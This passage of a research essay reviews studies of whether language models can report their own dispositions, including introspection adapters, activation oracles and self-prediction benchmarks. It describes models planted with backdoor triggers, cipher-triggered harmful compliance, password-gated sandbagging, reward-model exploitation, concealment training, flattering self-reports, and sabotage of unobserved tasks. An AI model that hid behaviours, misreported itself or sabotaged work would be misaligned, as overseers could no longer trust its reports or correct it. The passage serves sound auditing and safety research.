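These experiments show that training on behaviour alone can change a model's description of itself, and this change needs an explanation. They did not compare the models with an outside observer who had studied the same training examples, and who could easily have said that the models were reckless.

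The finetuning may push the model towards a familiar kind of character. The text it learned from contains many people who take risks and call themselves reckless, so a model that starts to act like them may start to talk like them too. The conversational game is harder to explain this way, because few characters in ordinary text try to make someone say a particular word, though some do.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain this way. They finetuned two models to make choices by weighing several attributes, with weights picked at random, so no stock character would have the same preferences. In separate conversations, where they couldn't see their choices, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.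 Reports from models without this finetuning correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01.

The random weights don't rule out the possibility that finetuning stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model would then look up a fact about itself without monitoring how it makes decisions. The description would still count as a represented disposition, and an honest reporter could state it, but it could become inaccurate if the preferences later changed.

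Lindsey cites one result that favours a closer connection between a model's choices and its description of them. Researchers made a model risk-seeking with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to its activations, and the model could still describe the tendency. Since a single pattern produced both the choices and the description, the two can hardly have been stored separately. But a pattern that represents risk in general might also make the model describe other people as risk-takers. Betley's team found that a model trained to have different attitudes to risk under different personas could tell those personas apart, which suggests that such descriptions need not apply to everyone.

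### Do self-descriptions keep up with behaviour?

A good test of a model's self-description is to change the model's behaviour twice and see whether the description changes too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They finetuned some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Both kinds of training are known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then finetuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

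After each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and had the models rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest. They asked for the ratings in several ways. In one, a model rated itself by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The averages below run from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
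|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 model versions, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as evidence that asking models about their own safety can give useful signals.

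The trivia models also show how such a signal could mislead. Retraining cut their measured harmfulness by about 39 percent but their self-rated harmfulness by about 77 percent. The gap was largest in the smaller models, which went on giving harmful responses while describing themselves as much safer. The two scales are not directly comparable, partly because the researchers counted only the worst of ten responses to each harmful prompt. Still, it would be odd for the self-ratings to recover so much faster than the behaviour if the models had based them directly on that behaviour.

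Vaugrante and colleagues accept that calling themselves misaligned may be another behaviour the models learned in training. The reversal doesn't rule this out, because the second round of finetuning could have changed the self-description too. Someone who knew only each model's stage of training could also have predicted much of the pattern. The safest conclusion is that finetuning tends to shift behaviour and self-description in the same direction, but not always by the same amount.

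### Estimating rates across many situations

Companies usually deploy models that nobody has deliberately given a quirk, and they want to know where those models are likely to go wrong. The broadest test of this comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used nine evaluations, which covered

- bias in decisions about people, and accuracy on exam questions;
- sycophancy, lying under pressure, and reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points;
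- misuse of forbidden tools, breaches of an airline's policy, and handing a customer over to a human;
- severe misconduct by agents, such as blackmail.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. The model predicts its rate for every subject. Blandfort and Pawar then calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is high if the model predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it abandons correct answers more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

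The experiments covered twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning. The crucial controls changed who the question was about, or who answered it, while keeping the information the same.

| Information given | Prediction by the model about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
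| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 for the same question about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 for another model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 for the same question about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves |

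The models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless when they had only a description to go on. The predictions improved when the models saw the exact questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked slightly better, though the difference is within the margin of error. Averaging the measured behaviour of the other models gave a correlation of +0.53.

Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. If models had special knowledge of themselves, their predictions should fit their own behaviour best. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02.

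This would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing individual to know. To check, the researchers estimated how much of each model's behaviour the other models fail to predict:

individual share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the individual share would be about 56 percent. The actual figure was about 4 percent for exam accuracy, where models tend to find the same subjects hard, and about 97 percent for breaches of airline policy. It is therefore unsurprising that models failed to predict their own exam results, but on some other tests there was plenty for them to know. The estimate is an upper limit because models may never be able to report some of these individual differences.

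The results show small signs that models have knowledge specific to themselves. After the researchers controlled for what other models' behaviour already predicted, self-predictions from the exact questions still added a correlation of +0.12, mostly in the tests of bias and sycophancy. Some of this may come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. In a preliminary analysis of exam accuracy, when models tried to predict another named model, their answers fitted their own behaviour (+0.28) better than that model's (+0.21). Apparently, seeing a question leads a model to work out its own response, which then influences its prediction about any model. That fits the idea of self-simulation and also explains why the word "you" in the question adds so little.

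### A flattering answer

The word "you" did consistently make models' predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher accuracy for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their tests of the 13 predictions they had written down in advance. Nine of those predictions held fully, one held partly and three failed.

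The models seem to treat the two questions as different kinds of request. When a model is asked what it would do, it often states a policy, such as that it would not give in, and puts the rate at exactly zero. The same model estimates a frequency for AI agents in general, and may reason that assistants are trained to please users. The question about its own behavior may therefore produce a decision instead of a forecast, as Levi's argument about deliberation suggested it could.

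To test whether the models knew their true rates and were hiding them, Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making an admission easier. In one, the model only had to say how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so it never admitted to any particular one. This recovered no useful signal. A question in slang that described the misbehaviour as common helped one model on one evaluation, but not the others. The researchers acknowledge that their methods can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

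### Where the tests are weak

The results are least informative about long agentic tasks, where self-knowledge would be most valuable. In an exam question, a model could see everything that defined a condition, but in four of the evaluations it saw only the opening of a longer interaction. To predict its own behaviour there, it also had to predict what a simulated customer or a piece of software would do many steps later. The final scoring of the airline tests included only seven conditions per model. Some of the strongest models never misbehaved on certain agentic tests, so there were no differences to predict. The researchers couldn't tell whether those models were safe or had recognised that they were being tested.

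Another option is to have a model act out invented scenarios and measure what it does. The results correlated only weakly with where the model would misbehave overall (+0.14), but the correlation was +0.56 on the blackmail-style scenarios, far higher than for any form of asking the model.

The comparison between small and large models is also imprecise. On the four evaluations suitable for it, the frontier models' accounts of themselves were better by 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17. Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that self-knowledge improves with scale, but they could have missed a modest improvement. They also used only low levels of reasoning effort.

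Correlation ignores the overall level of a prediction, too. A model that gave way in 20, 30 and 40 percent of cases in three subjects would score zero if it predicted 30 percent for each, even though it predicted its average exactly. This limitation doesn't seem to have hidden much self-knowledge here, because when models misjudged how often they misbehaved, the average of other models' self-reports was usually wrong by almost the same amount.

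### Teaching a model its own rates

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to do this directly. They showed each model a few related questions and trained it to state how often it would answer "yes" to others like them. In another version, they trained it to state how far its rate differed from a typical model's.

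The models learned to predict their own behaviour better. After the second kind of training, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions about new categories of questions and its behaviour rose from +0.47 to +0.84. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, by a large amount in Llama and very little in Gemma, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. This resembles the announced forecast that changes how often an agent skips its tests, except that here the change is in the weights. On the main evaluations, the training improved predictions about bias from a description, but did not consistently improve predictions about sycophancy or exam accuracy.

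The researchers then repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 examples about single prompts.

| Model | Accuracy on single prompts | Correlation for rates, from a description | Correlation for rates, with exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
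| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

All four models became better at predicting single answers, but none became much better at predicting rates, so doing well on the first task is poor evidence that a model can do the second.

Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that the gains didn't spread because finetuning only added a memorised link between a type of question and a number. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far, which produces the probabilities for what comes next. When a model reads a prompt, the forward pass has to compute something about the coming answer, so finetuning only needs to connect that information to the model's report. But a rate across many contexts is a property of the whole policy. No single forward pass represents it, just as no single run of the refund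 network computes how often it misbehaves, so finetuning has no such information to connect to the report.

The last column of the table poses a problem for this conjecture. A model that sees the exact questions could in principle simulate its answer to each one, and the researchers could average the results. Training that improved simulation should therefore have improved the rates in that column. Blandfort and Pawar attribute the remaining difficulty to randomness, since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs and has to judge how often. Some of the evaluations also require the model to foresee a second turn of conversation or to know whether its answer is correct, and single-prompt training may not help with either.

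Models finetuned to take risks can describe that tendency, even though it spans many contexts. This could be consistent with the conjecture, because the finetuning pushes a model's choices in one direction almost everywhere, so a single feature, active in each forward pass, could affect both its choices and its descriptions of itself. Ordinary training produces tendencies that vary much more across contexts. For example, a model may give in to users more often on law than on chemistry without having any feature that represents the difference.

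The study examined only inputs and outputs, so the conjecture remains untested. The researchers propose showing a model all the questions in a condition together, asking for an overall rate, and comparing it with the average of the model's predictions for each question separately. If combining many answers is the obstacle, the overall estimate should be worse, even though the model has the same information. They also propose having the model write out its answer before predicting, to see whether it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted. The most direct test would be to train a probe to predict a model's measured rates from its activations. If the probe succeeded where the model's own reports failed, the activations would contain information missing from those reports.

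## What a trained reporter can say about an unrepresented disposition

A trained reporter might recover information that a model's own answers leave out, but only if the model represents that information. The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope for has the same limit, because it only converts the predictor's understanding of the situation into human terms.

If someone asks whether the coding model would sabotage an unobserved task, and the model has never represented that disposition, the translator has nothing to translate. But the reporter is a neural network, so it will still output some answer to any question.

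### Four possible answers

The reporter could answer "I don't know," which would be very useful because people would then know to run a test instead. But it would have to detect that the information is missing, and a network can learn to translate the information a model does represent without learning to do this.

A trained reporter could give a generic forecast, such as that AI coding assistants sabotage one task in ten. The forecast might be accurate on average across many models, but it couldn't distinguish the coding model from its honest twin.

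A trained reporter could act as a human simulator, giving the answer a person would guess from evidence that people can see, such as a clean test record. It would then give an excellent report on a model that behaves well only during tests. Because its answers are about the particular model being studied, they are more persuasive than a generic forecast and also more dangerous.

The reporter could instead calculate the answer itself, by analysing the weights or running the model on an imagined version of the situation. The answer might be correct, but the reporter would have discovered it rather than translated it from something the model already represented.

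All of these answers satisfy ELK's success condition, since the model knows no better one. The one people get depends on how they train the reporter.

### What training rewards

Researchers can put a model in a situation and record what it does, which gives them a correct label even if every human would have guessed wrong. This is one advantage of training on behaviour rather than hidden thefts, since nobody can label a theft that fooled every human.

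Suppose a company stages 1,000 situations and finds that the coding model plants a bug in 100 of them. The company trains a reporter to give a probability of sabotage for each situation. The penalty is again the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model planted a bug and 0 if it didn't.

| Reporter's method | Average penalty in staged situations | Answer in a situation nobody has staged |
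|---|---|---|
| Always say 50%, to express ignorance | 0.25 | 50% |
| Always give the generic rate of 10% | 0.09 | 10% |
| Say what a person who had read the test results would say | 0 | Whatever that person would infer |
| Calculate the model's behaviour correctly | 0 | Right, if the calculation still works there |

Training therefore favours a generic forecast over an admission of ignorance. Allowing the reporter to say "I don't know" in words doesn't change this much. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and "I don't know" scores 0. Always answering "no", which is right 90% of the time, then scores 0.9 − 0.1w points on average. This is better than answering "I don't know" as long as w is below 9.

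Training rewards a correct calculation, if the reporter is powerful enough to learn one, but it gives the same score to an imitation of a well-informed person. The company can test the reporter on staged situations held back from training, which will expose a reporter that has only memorised results. This test won't expose a reporter that goes wrong only in situations unlike any the company can stage, such as a real opportunity to act unobserved or a trigger that nobody has thought of. These are the situations people most want to know about, and the company can't draw a random sample of them.

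Researchers can partly get around this by planting behaviours themselves. If they train a model to misbehave after a certain phrase, they know the right answer to a question about that behaviour without having to find the phrase. They can then train a reporter on many such models and hope that it works on a model whose behaviour nobody planted.

### Reading activations or running changed weights

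One of the two main kinds of trained reporter for language models, the activation oracle, reads the activations from a particular input. It cannot distinguish models with different dispositions if their activations on that input are identical, as they are for the refund network and its sound version on a Tuesday.

An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe itself. It is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. The number of columns in B is the rank, and a lower rank means a simpler change.

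*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of a finetuned model as

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ,

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and τᵢ for the change that finetuning made. The adapter doesn't receive τᵢ as a list of numbers to study. Instead, the model runs with τᵢ and the adapter both in place. Since the adapter and the question can be the same for every finetuned model, any systematic difference between the models' answers must come from τᵢ.

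Another approach treats the weights purely as data. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a separate network to work out what a LoRA does from its numbers alone. They first had to convert each LoRA to a standard form, because different pairs of tables can have the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product unchanged. Their network could then classify what a LoRA was for and predict how well it performed. These answers are clearly fresh calculation, since the finetuned model is never run to produce them.

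### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle from a copy of the model it would read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, where the researchers add activations from the model being read. They trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about instructions in the model's prompt, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the place the activations came from.

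The researchers tested the oracles on models that gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle correctly answered about 14 percent of questions about that person, while the models themselves correctly answered more than 80 percent when asked directly.

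In these tests, the model had relevant information for the oracle to translate. A model that gives good hints about the word "moon" is using information about the moon, and a name can trigger recall of stored facts. The results are encouraging for ordinary ELK questions, but they don't show that an oracle can tell how a model would act on a completely different input. Karvonen and colleagues also note that they didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

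Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran into this problem repeatedly in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They gave a model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool, and collected 54 phrases that occurred naturally in its reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle had to judge from the activations on these phrases whether information was missing. It never correctly identified the missing information, gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and flagged missing information in 59 percent of the cases where nothing was missing. In another test, it had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and it kept producing "10" and "12" whatever the problem was.

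Some apparent successes came from the oracle's own knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than an oracle given them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends always including a run without activations. This check would be especially valuable for questions about future behaviour, because an answer that stays the same without the activations is a generic forecast and contains no information about the particular model.

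Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that oracles learn to make things up because they are trained to answer many questions about details that are probably hard to retrieve from the activations. They replaced these questions with ones about what the model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the activations could plausibly contain the answer. Together with several other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still hallucinate often. Removing unanswerable questions also gives the oracle no practice in recognising them, which it would need to do when a disposition isn't represented.

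*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that oracles' stated confidence carries no useful signal. In one example, an oracle gave 100 percent for both a right answer and a wrong one. Sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed worked much better, giving 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on secret words rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent when they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, though just 19.4 percent of items met that threshold.

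But agreement could be misleading for an unrepresented disposition, because a reporter that has learned a generic forecast may give it every time, making the forecast look very reliable.

### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at reading that model. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained some oracles on activations from these copies and one on activations from the original model. The figures below are for models that willingly gave hints and were trained only on the secret-word task.

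| Source of the oracle's training activations | How often it named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model was much more likely to name "moon", and vice versa. The differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints, and all the oracles did worse on those models.

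A simple classifier could identify the missing word from the oracle's internal states far more often than chance, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers partly restored the right answer. So the oracle still contained the information but had learned not to output it.

Bersia and Gaintseva don't fully explain why this happens. A plausible reason is that the hidden word affected the activations throughout training, while the training questions were about other things, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, dispositions could be even harder to report than secret words. A model's disposition stays the same on every input as long as its weights don't change, and an oracle trained on that model alone might learn to ignore any trace of it.

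In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a reader without labelled questions. The reader describes an activation in words, and a second network is trained to rebuild the activation from that description, so the description has to contain information about the activation. Training therefore rewards the reader for mentioning a disposition only if the activation contains some trace of it.

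### Introspection adapters

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind introspection adapters in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 small changes to a model's weights. Each change made the model bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of these changes to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

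The adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for the models' answers without it, even though the question didn't contain the trigger code. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible space, which it had never encountered in training. An adapter can therefore report a behaviour that the current input doesn't trigger. But the question was only about the topic, not the trigger. An adapter trained on hidden topics was also essentially useless at summarising the news stories that other models had learned.

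Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and far more varied behaviours. They finetuned 682 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories. One version introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, another always chose the cheapest house, and others played down fire risks or answered maths questions correctly only after a password. They then trained the adapter in two stages.

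1. The researchers attached the same adapter to each finetuned model in turn. They asked a general question, such as whether it had any unusual behaviours on certain prompts, and trained the adapter to make the model give a correct description in the first person. Only the adapter's weights changed.
2. They tried the adapter on models they had held back, and another language model scored each report from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least 2 points lower. This is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

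The loss in the first stage is

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x, θ₀ + τᵢ + A)],

where A now stands for the whole adapter, x for the question and y for the correct description. The loss is high when the model with both changes in place gives the correct description a low probability. E means the average over all the models and questions. Because the same A has to work for every model, it can't simply store one model's answer.

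Their main adapter used six of the eight categories. They tested it on models that other researchers had made in quite different ways.

### Results on AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing tools. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of praising everything that researchers at the AI company Anthropic show the model. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model with a particular tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour is right.

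With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that looked inside the models. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Its lead over other tools may be smaller than these success rates suggest. In a revised version of AuditBench, a tool that has the models continue many varied pieces of raw text reaches 58.0 percent, though the two papers' figures come from separate experiments.

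AuditBench is a good test of whether a tool can get past concealment, but it provides little evidence about unrepresented dispositions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of the models readily confessed to their behaviours before they were trained not to, and took this as a sign that the models were aware of them. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents that described it in plain language. The adapter may mostly have been undoing the training against confession.

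### A missing objective and a missing cipher

A harder test used a model that exploits 52 fictional biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The model had been trained to conceal this. Over 100 questions, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The model had generalised to one of the 16 without direct training. This suggests that the adapter can do more than repeat the training examples, but a single case is weak evidence, especially as the model had also been trained on synthetic documents.

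The adapter never reported the objective that connected all the behaviours, which was to get high scores from a reward model. Shenoy and colleagues point out that they had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, so its training included no examples of finding a common cause.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the model had no representation of its objective. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used the same model and trained an adapter to act as an honest second persona that reviews the model's answers. One review explained that the model had mentioned a country's population because its reward model favoured such details. The persona correctly judged 96 percent of answers overall, compared with 72 percent for the original Llama model reviewing them from outside. The persona judged existing answers and did not predict behaviour in new conditions,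 but the results show that the model had usable information about its reward model. The introspection adapter's failure to report this information therefore wasn't good evidence that the model lacked it.

Shenoy and colleagues also made nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain text. Another language model summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 57.8 percent of runs, and seven of the nine models had such a run. The correct guesses were that the model complied with harmful requests, but the adapter's reports never mentioned the cipher. The researchers attribute this to the ciphers' names appearing only in the user's messages, which the model had not learned to produce.

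The adapter had found the behaviour but not the condition that triggers it. An auditor who read that the model obeyed harmful requests would probably test it with some in plain English, see it refuse, and conclude that the report was wrong.

### Invented behaviours

The adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues found that these invented behaviours tend to come from the adapter's training set and are especially common when the adapter is attached to the original model. In one case that counted as a success on a cipher model, one of the adapter's other four guesses was a common invention, that the model played down medical emergencies.

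This is unsurprising because every model in the training set had a planted behaviour, so "I have no unusual behaviours" was never the right answer. When there is nothing to report, the adapter seems to fall back on a generic forecast of what finetuned models tend to do. The forecast also depends on the mix of models in the training set. In one comparison, adding harmless role-playing models cut the average rate at which the adapter correctly described AuditBench's misaligned behaviours from 40.5 to 25.6 percent.

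The adapter's answers can mix a real signal with generic content, as they did for two models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The adapter described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of its responses about these models, against 15.8 percent for comparable models that didn't underperform. But it usually got the details wrong. It would say, for example, that the model would fail questions about current events unless it received a password, which follows the style of the adapter's own training examples. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may have picked up on an unrelated similarity between these models and those in its training set.

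A more basic problem is that some labels described what a model had trained on rather than what it would do. Some of the training models never showed their planted behaviour when the researchers tested them, but the adapter was still trained to report that behaviour. Leaving these models out made no clear difference in an experiment with a smaller model. Even so, an adapter could score well by detecting traces of the training data, and it would then miss a disposition that had arisen by accident.

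The finetuning method also seems to affect how well the adapter can report a behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) investigates a failure of the adapter on models that were finetuned at a higher rank than the adapter's training models, with the last ten layers left unchanged. If the same behaviour is easier or harder to report depending on how it was planted, success with one method is weak evidence that the adapter can report behaviour that nobody planted.

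### Does the adapter reveal knowledge or create it?

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters bring out an ability the models already have. Their best evidence is that very small adapters work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer kept 68.9 percent of the performance of a rank-16 adapter that covered every layer. Even adding one fixed vector to the activations at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common as without an adapter.

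A rank-1 adapter can only shift a layer's output in one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the word the model is processing. It's hard to see how such a simple change could contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the details of each report must come from the finetuned model, and this part of the argument is convincing.

But it doesn't follow that the model already knew about the behaviour, because a small change can start a new calculation. In the refund network, an adapter that added 1 to the weekend input would make the network process a large Tuesday request as a Saturday one, and the total would be 1 in the faulty network and −1 in the sound one. That adapter is a single number, yet it exposes a difference between the two networks that neither had represented. An adapter's size limits how much information it can add, but not how much new computation it can trigger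 in the rest of the network.

Shenoy and colleagues also looked inside a model without the adapter using the logit lens, a method that translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they make most likely. In their example, the model added safety warnings to every sentence. When it answered a question about itself, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in its middle layers but faded before the final layer. With the adapter, these words lasted through the final layer.

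This fits the idea that the information was already there. However, if a model adds safety warnings to every sentence, the researchers might have been observing it starting to produce one in its answer. A behaviour that needs a trigger would be a better example, because an ordinary question about the model shouldn't set it off.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that finetuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject. An adapter could learn to amplify such traces. Shenoy and colleagues tried to limit this by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, among other precautions. A tendency that comes from ordinary training might leave no such trace.

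The adapter had some success with behaviours that weren't newly added to the model. In one experiment, the researchers started all of the adapter's training from models that already had an AuditBench behaviour, and never trained the adapter to report that behaviour. It still described the behaviour in 8 to 10 percent of its answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent when they planted the behaviour afterwards and none without the adapter. So the adapter doesn't depend entirely on a recent change to the weights, although it works much better with one.

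How far people should trust the reports depends partly on whether training revealed knowledge the model already had or created it. A coding agent that relies on an estimate of its own behaviour to plan its work plans worse when the estimate is wrong, which gives some reason to expect the estimate to be right even where nobody has checked. But if the estimate exists only because researchers trained an adapter, only their labels have ever corrected it, and it could go wrong unnoticed in conditions where they had no labels.

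### Evidence that could settle it

To test whether an adapter finds information already in a model or creates it, researchers could make many pairs of models that behave alike except after a trigger, when one misbehaves and the other does honest work. Both models should train on the trigger equally often, so that exposure to it doesn't distinguish them. The researchers would ask each model a neutral question with no adapter attached, then train a probe on the activations to predict which model in each pair would misbehave. If the probe worked on new pairs, the information was there before the adapter. If the probe failed but an adapter succeeded, that would suggest the adapter had created the information, though a better probe might still find it in the original activations.

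A successful probe wouldn't by itself show that the model knew about its disposition, since the information might be a side effect that the model never uses. To test this, researchers could erase the pattern the probe found and see what else changes. If the model still misbehaved after the trigger but got worse at predicting what a copy of itself would do, it had been using the information for something besides the behaviour. If an adapter also stopped working, it had probably been reading the same information.

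In one version of their method, Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on only after the model had finished its answer, so the honest persona had to work with activations the model had produced without it. Accuracy fell from 96 percent to between 85 and 87 percent, still well above the outside reviewer's 72 percent. Much of what the persona reported was apparently available in those activations. The rest may have depended on the adapter changing how the model processed the conversation, but Dietz and colleagues note that switching the adapter on late also limits what it can learn. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for introspection adapters.

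*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers a way to study which weights a report depends on. The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair started from the same point and learned from the same data to make decisions like the same character. They differed only in the frozen adapter underneath, which came from either an early or a late stage of a previous training run. The model described its preferences accurately only with the late-stage frozen adapter. The researchers then estimated how much each weight contributed to the decisions and to the descriptions.

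If accurate descriptions depend on the same weights as the decisions, the model is probably not just reciting a separately stored fact about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises that concern about earlier experiments. Shared weights would not show whether the connection existed before the previous training run or whether that run created it.

The most informative test for safety would use behaviour that nobody planted. Researchers could measure how often an ordinary model gives in to users in each of 50 subjects, then have an adapter trained only on planted behaviours predict those rates. They would also need a control for generic forecasts, such as predictions from the same adapter attached to a different model. If these matched the first model's rates just as well, the adapter would have learned only how language models generally behave.

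## Searching for behaviour instead of asking about it

If a model doesn't represent a disposition, people can still look for the behaviour itself. They can search for an input that produces it, or estimate how often such inputs come up without having to find one. A login program shows why these tasks are different.

### Accepting a password without being able to state it

A well-designed login program stores a hash of its user's password instead of the password itself. The hash is a fixed-length string that a one-way function computes from the password. Hashing a password takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a strong password from its hash. When someone types a password, the program hashes it and unlocks if the result matches the stored hash.

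The program therefore responds correctly to the password but can't print it. A thief who copied the whole program couldn't find the password by reading it either. If the password is 20 random characters from a set of 95, there are about 3.6 × 10^39 possibilities. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^20 years.

| What the program stores | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The hash | Unlock when someone types the password |
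| The hash, and a note that a password exists | Also warn a visitor that there is a password |
| The password itself | Also tell the visitor what the password is |

A model with a trigger could be in any of these positions. If it only responds to the trigger, an honest reporter has nothing to translate. If it knows that it has a trigger but not what it is, the reporter can at least warn people to keep looking. The backdoored models that Betley's team tested were mostly in between, since they could pick their trigger from a list but usually couldn't name it. Picking from a list shows less than it seems to, because a login program could also find its password on a list by hashing every entry.

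Ordinary training gives a network no reason to build a cryptographic hash, so real triggers probably leave more readable traces than this.

### Finding a bad context

In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) propose searching directly for an input that would make the model misbehave. Suppose a model behaves innocuously in context A but in some sense "knows" that in a related context B it would lie, ignore a security bug or put a backdoor in code. They want a method that produces B when given A. For the coding model, A might be an ordinary bug fix under review, and B the same task with convincing evidence that the logs are off.

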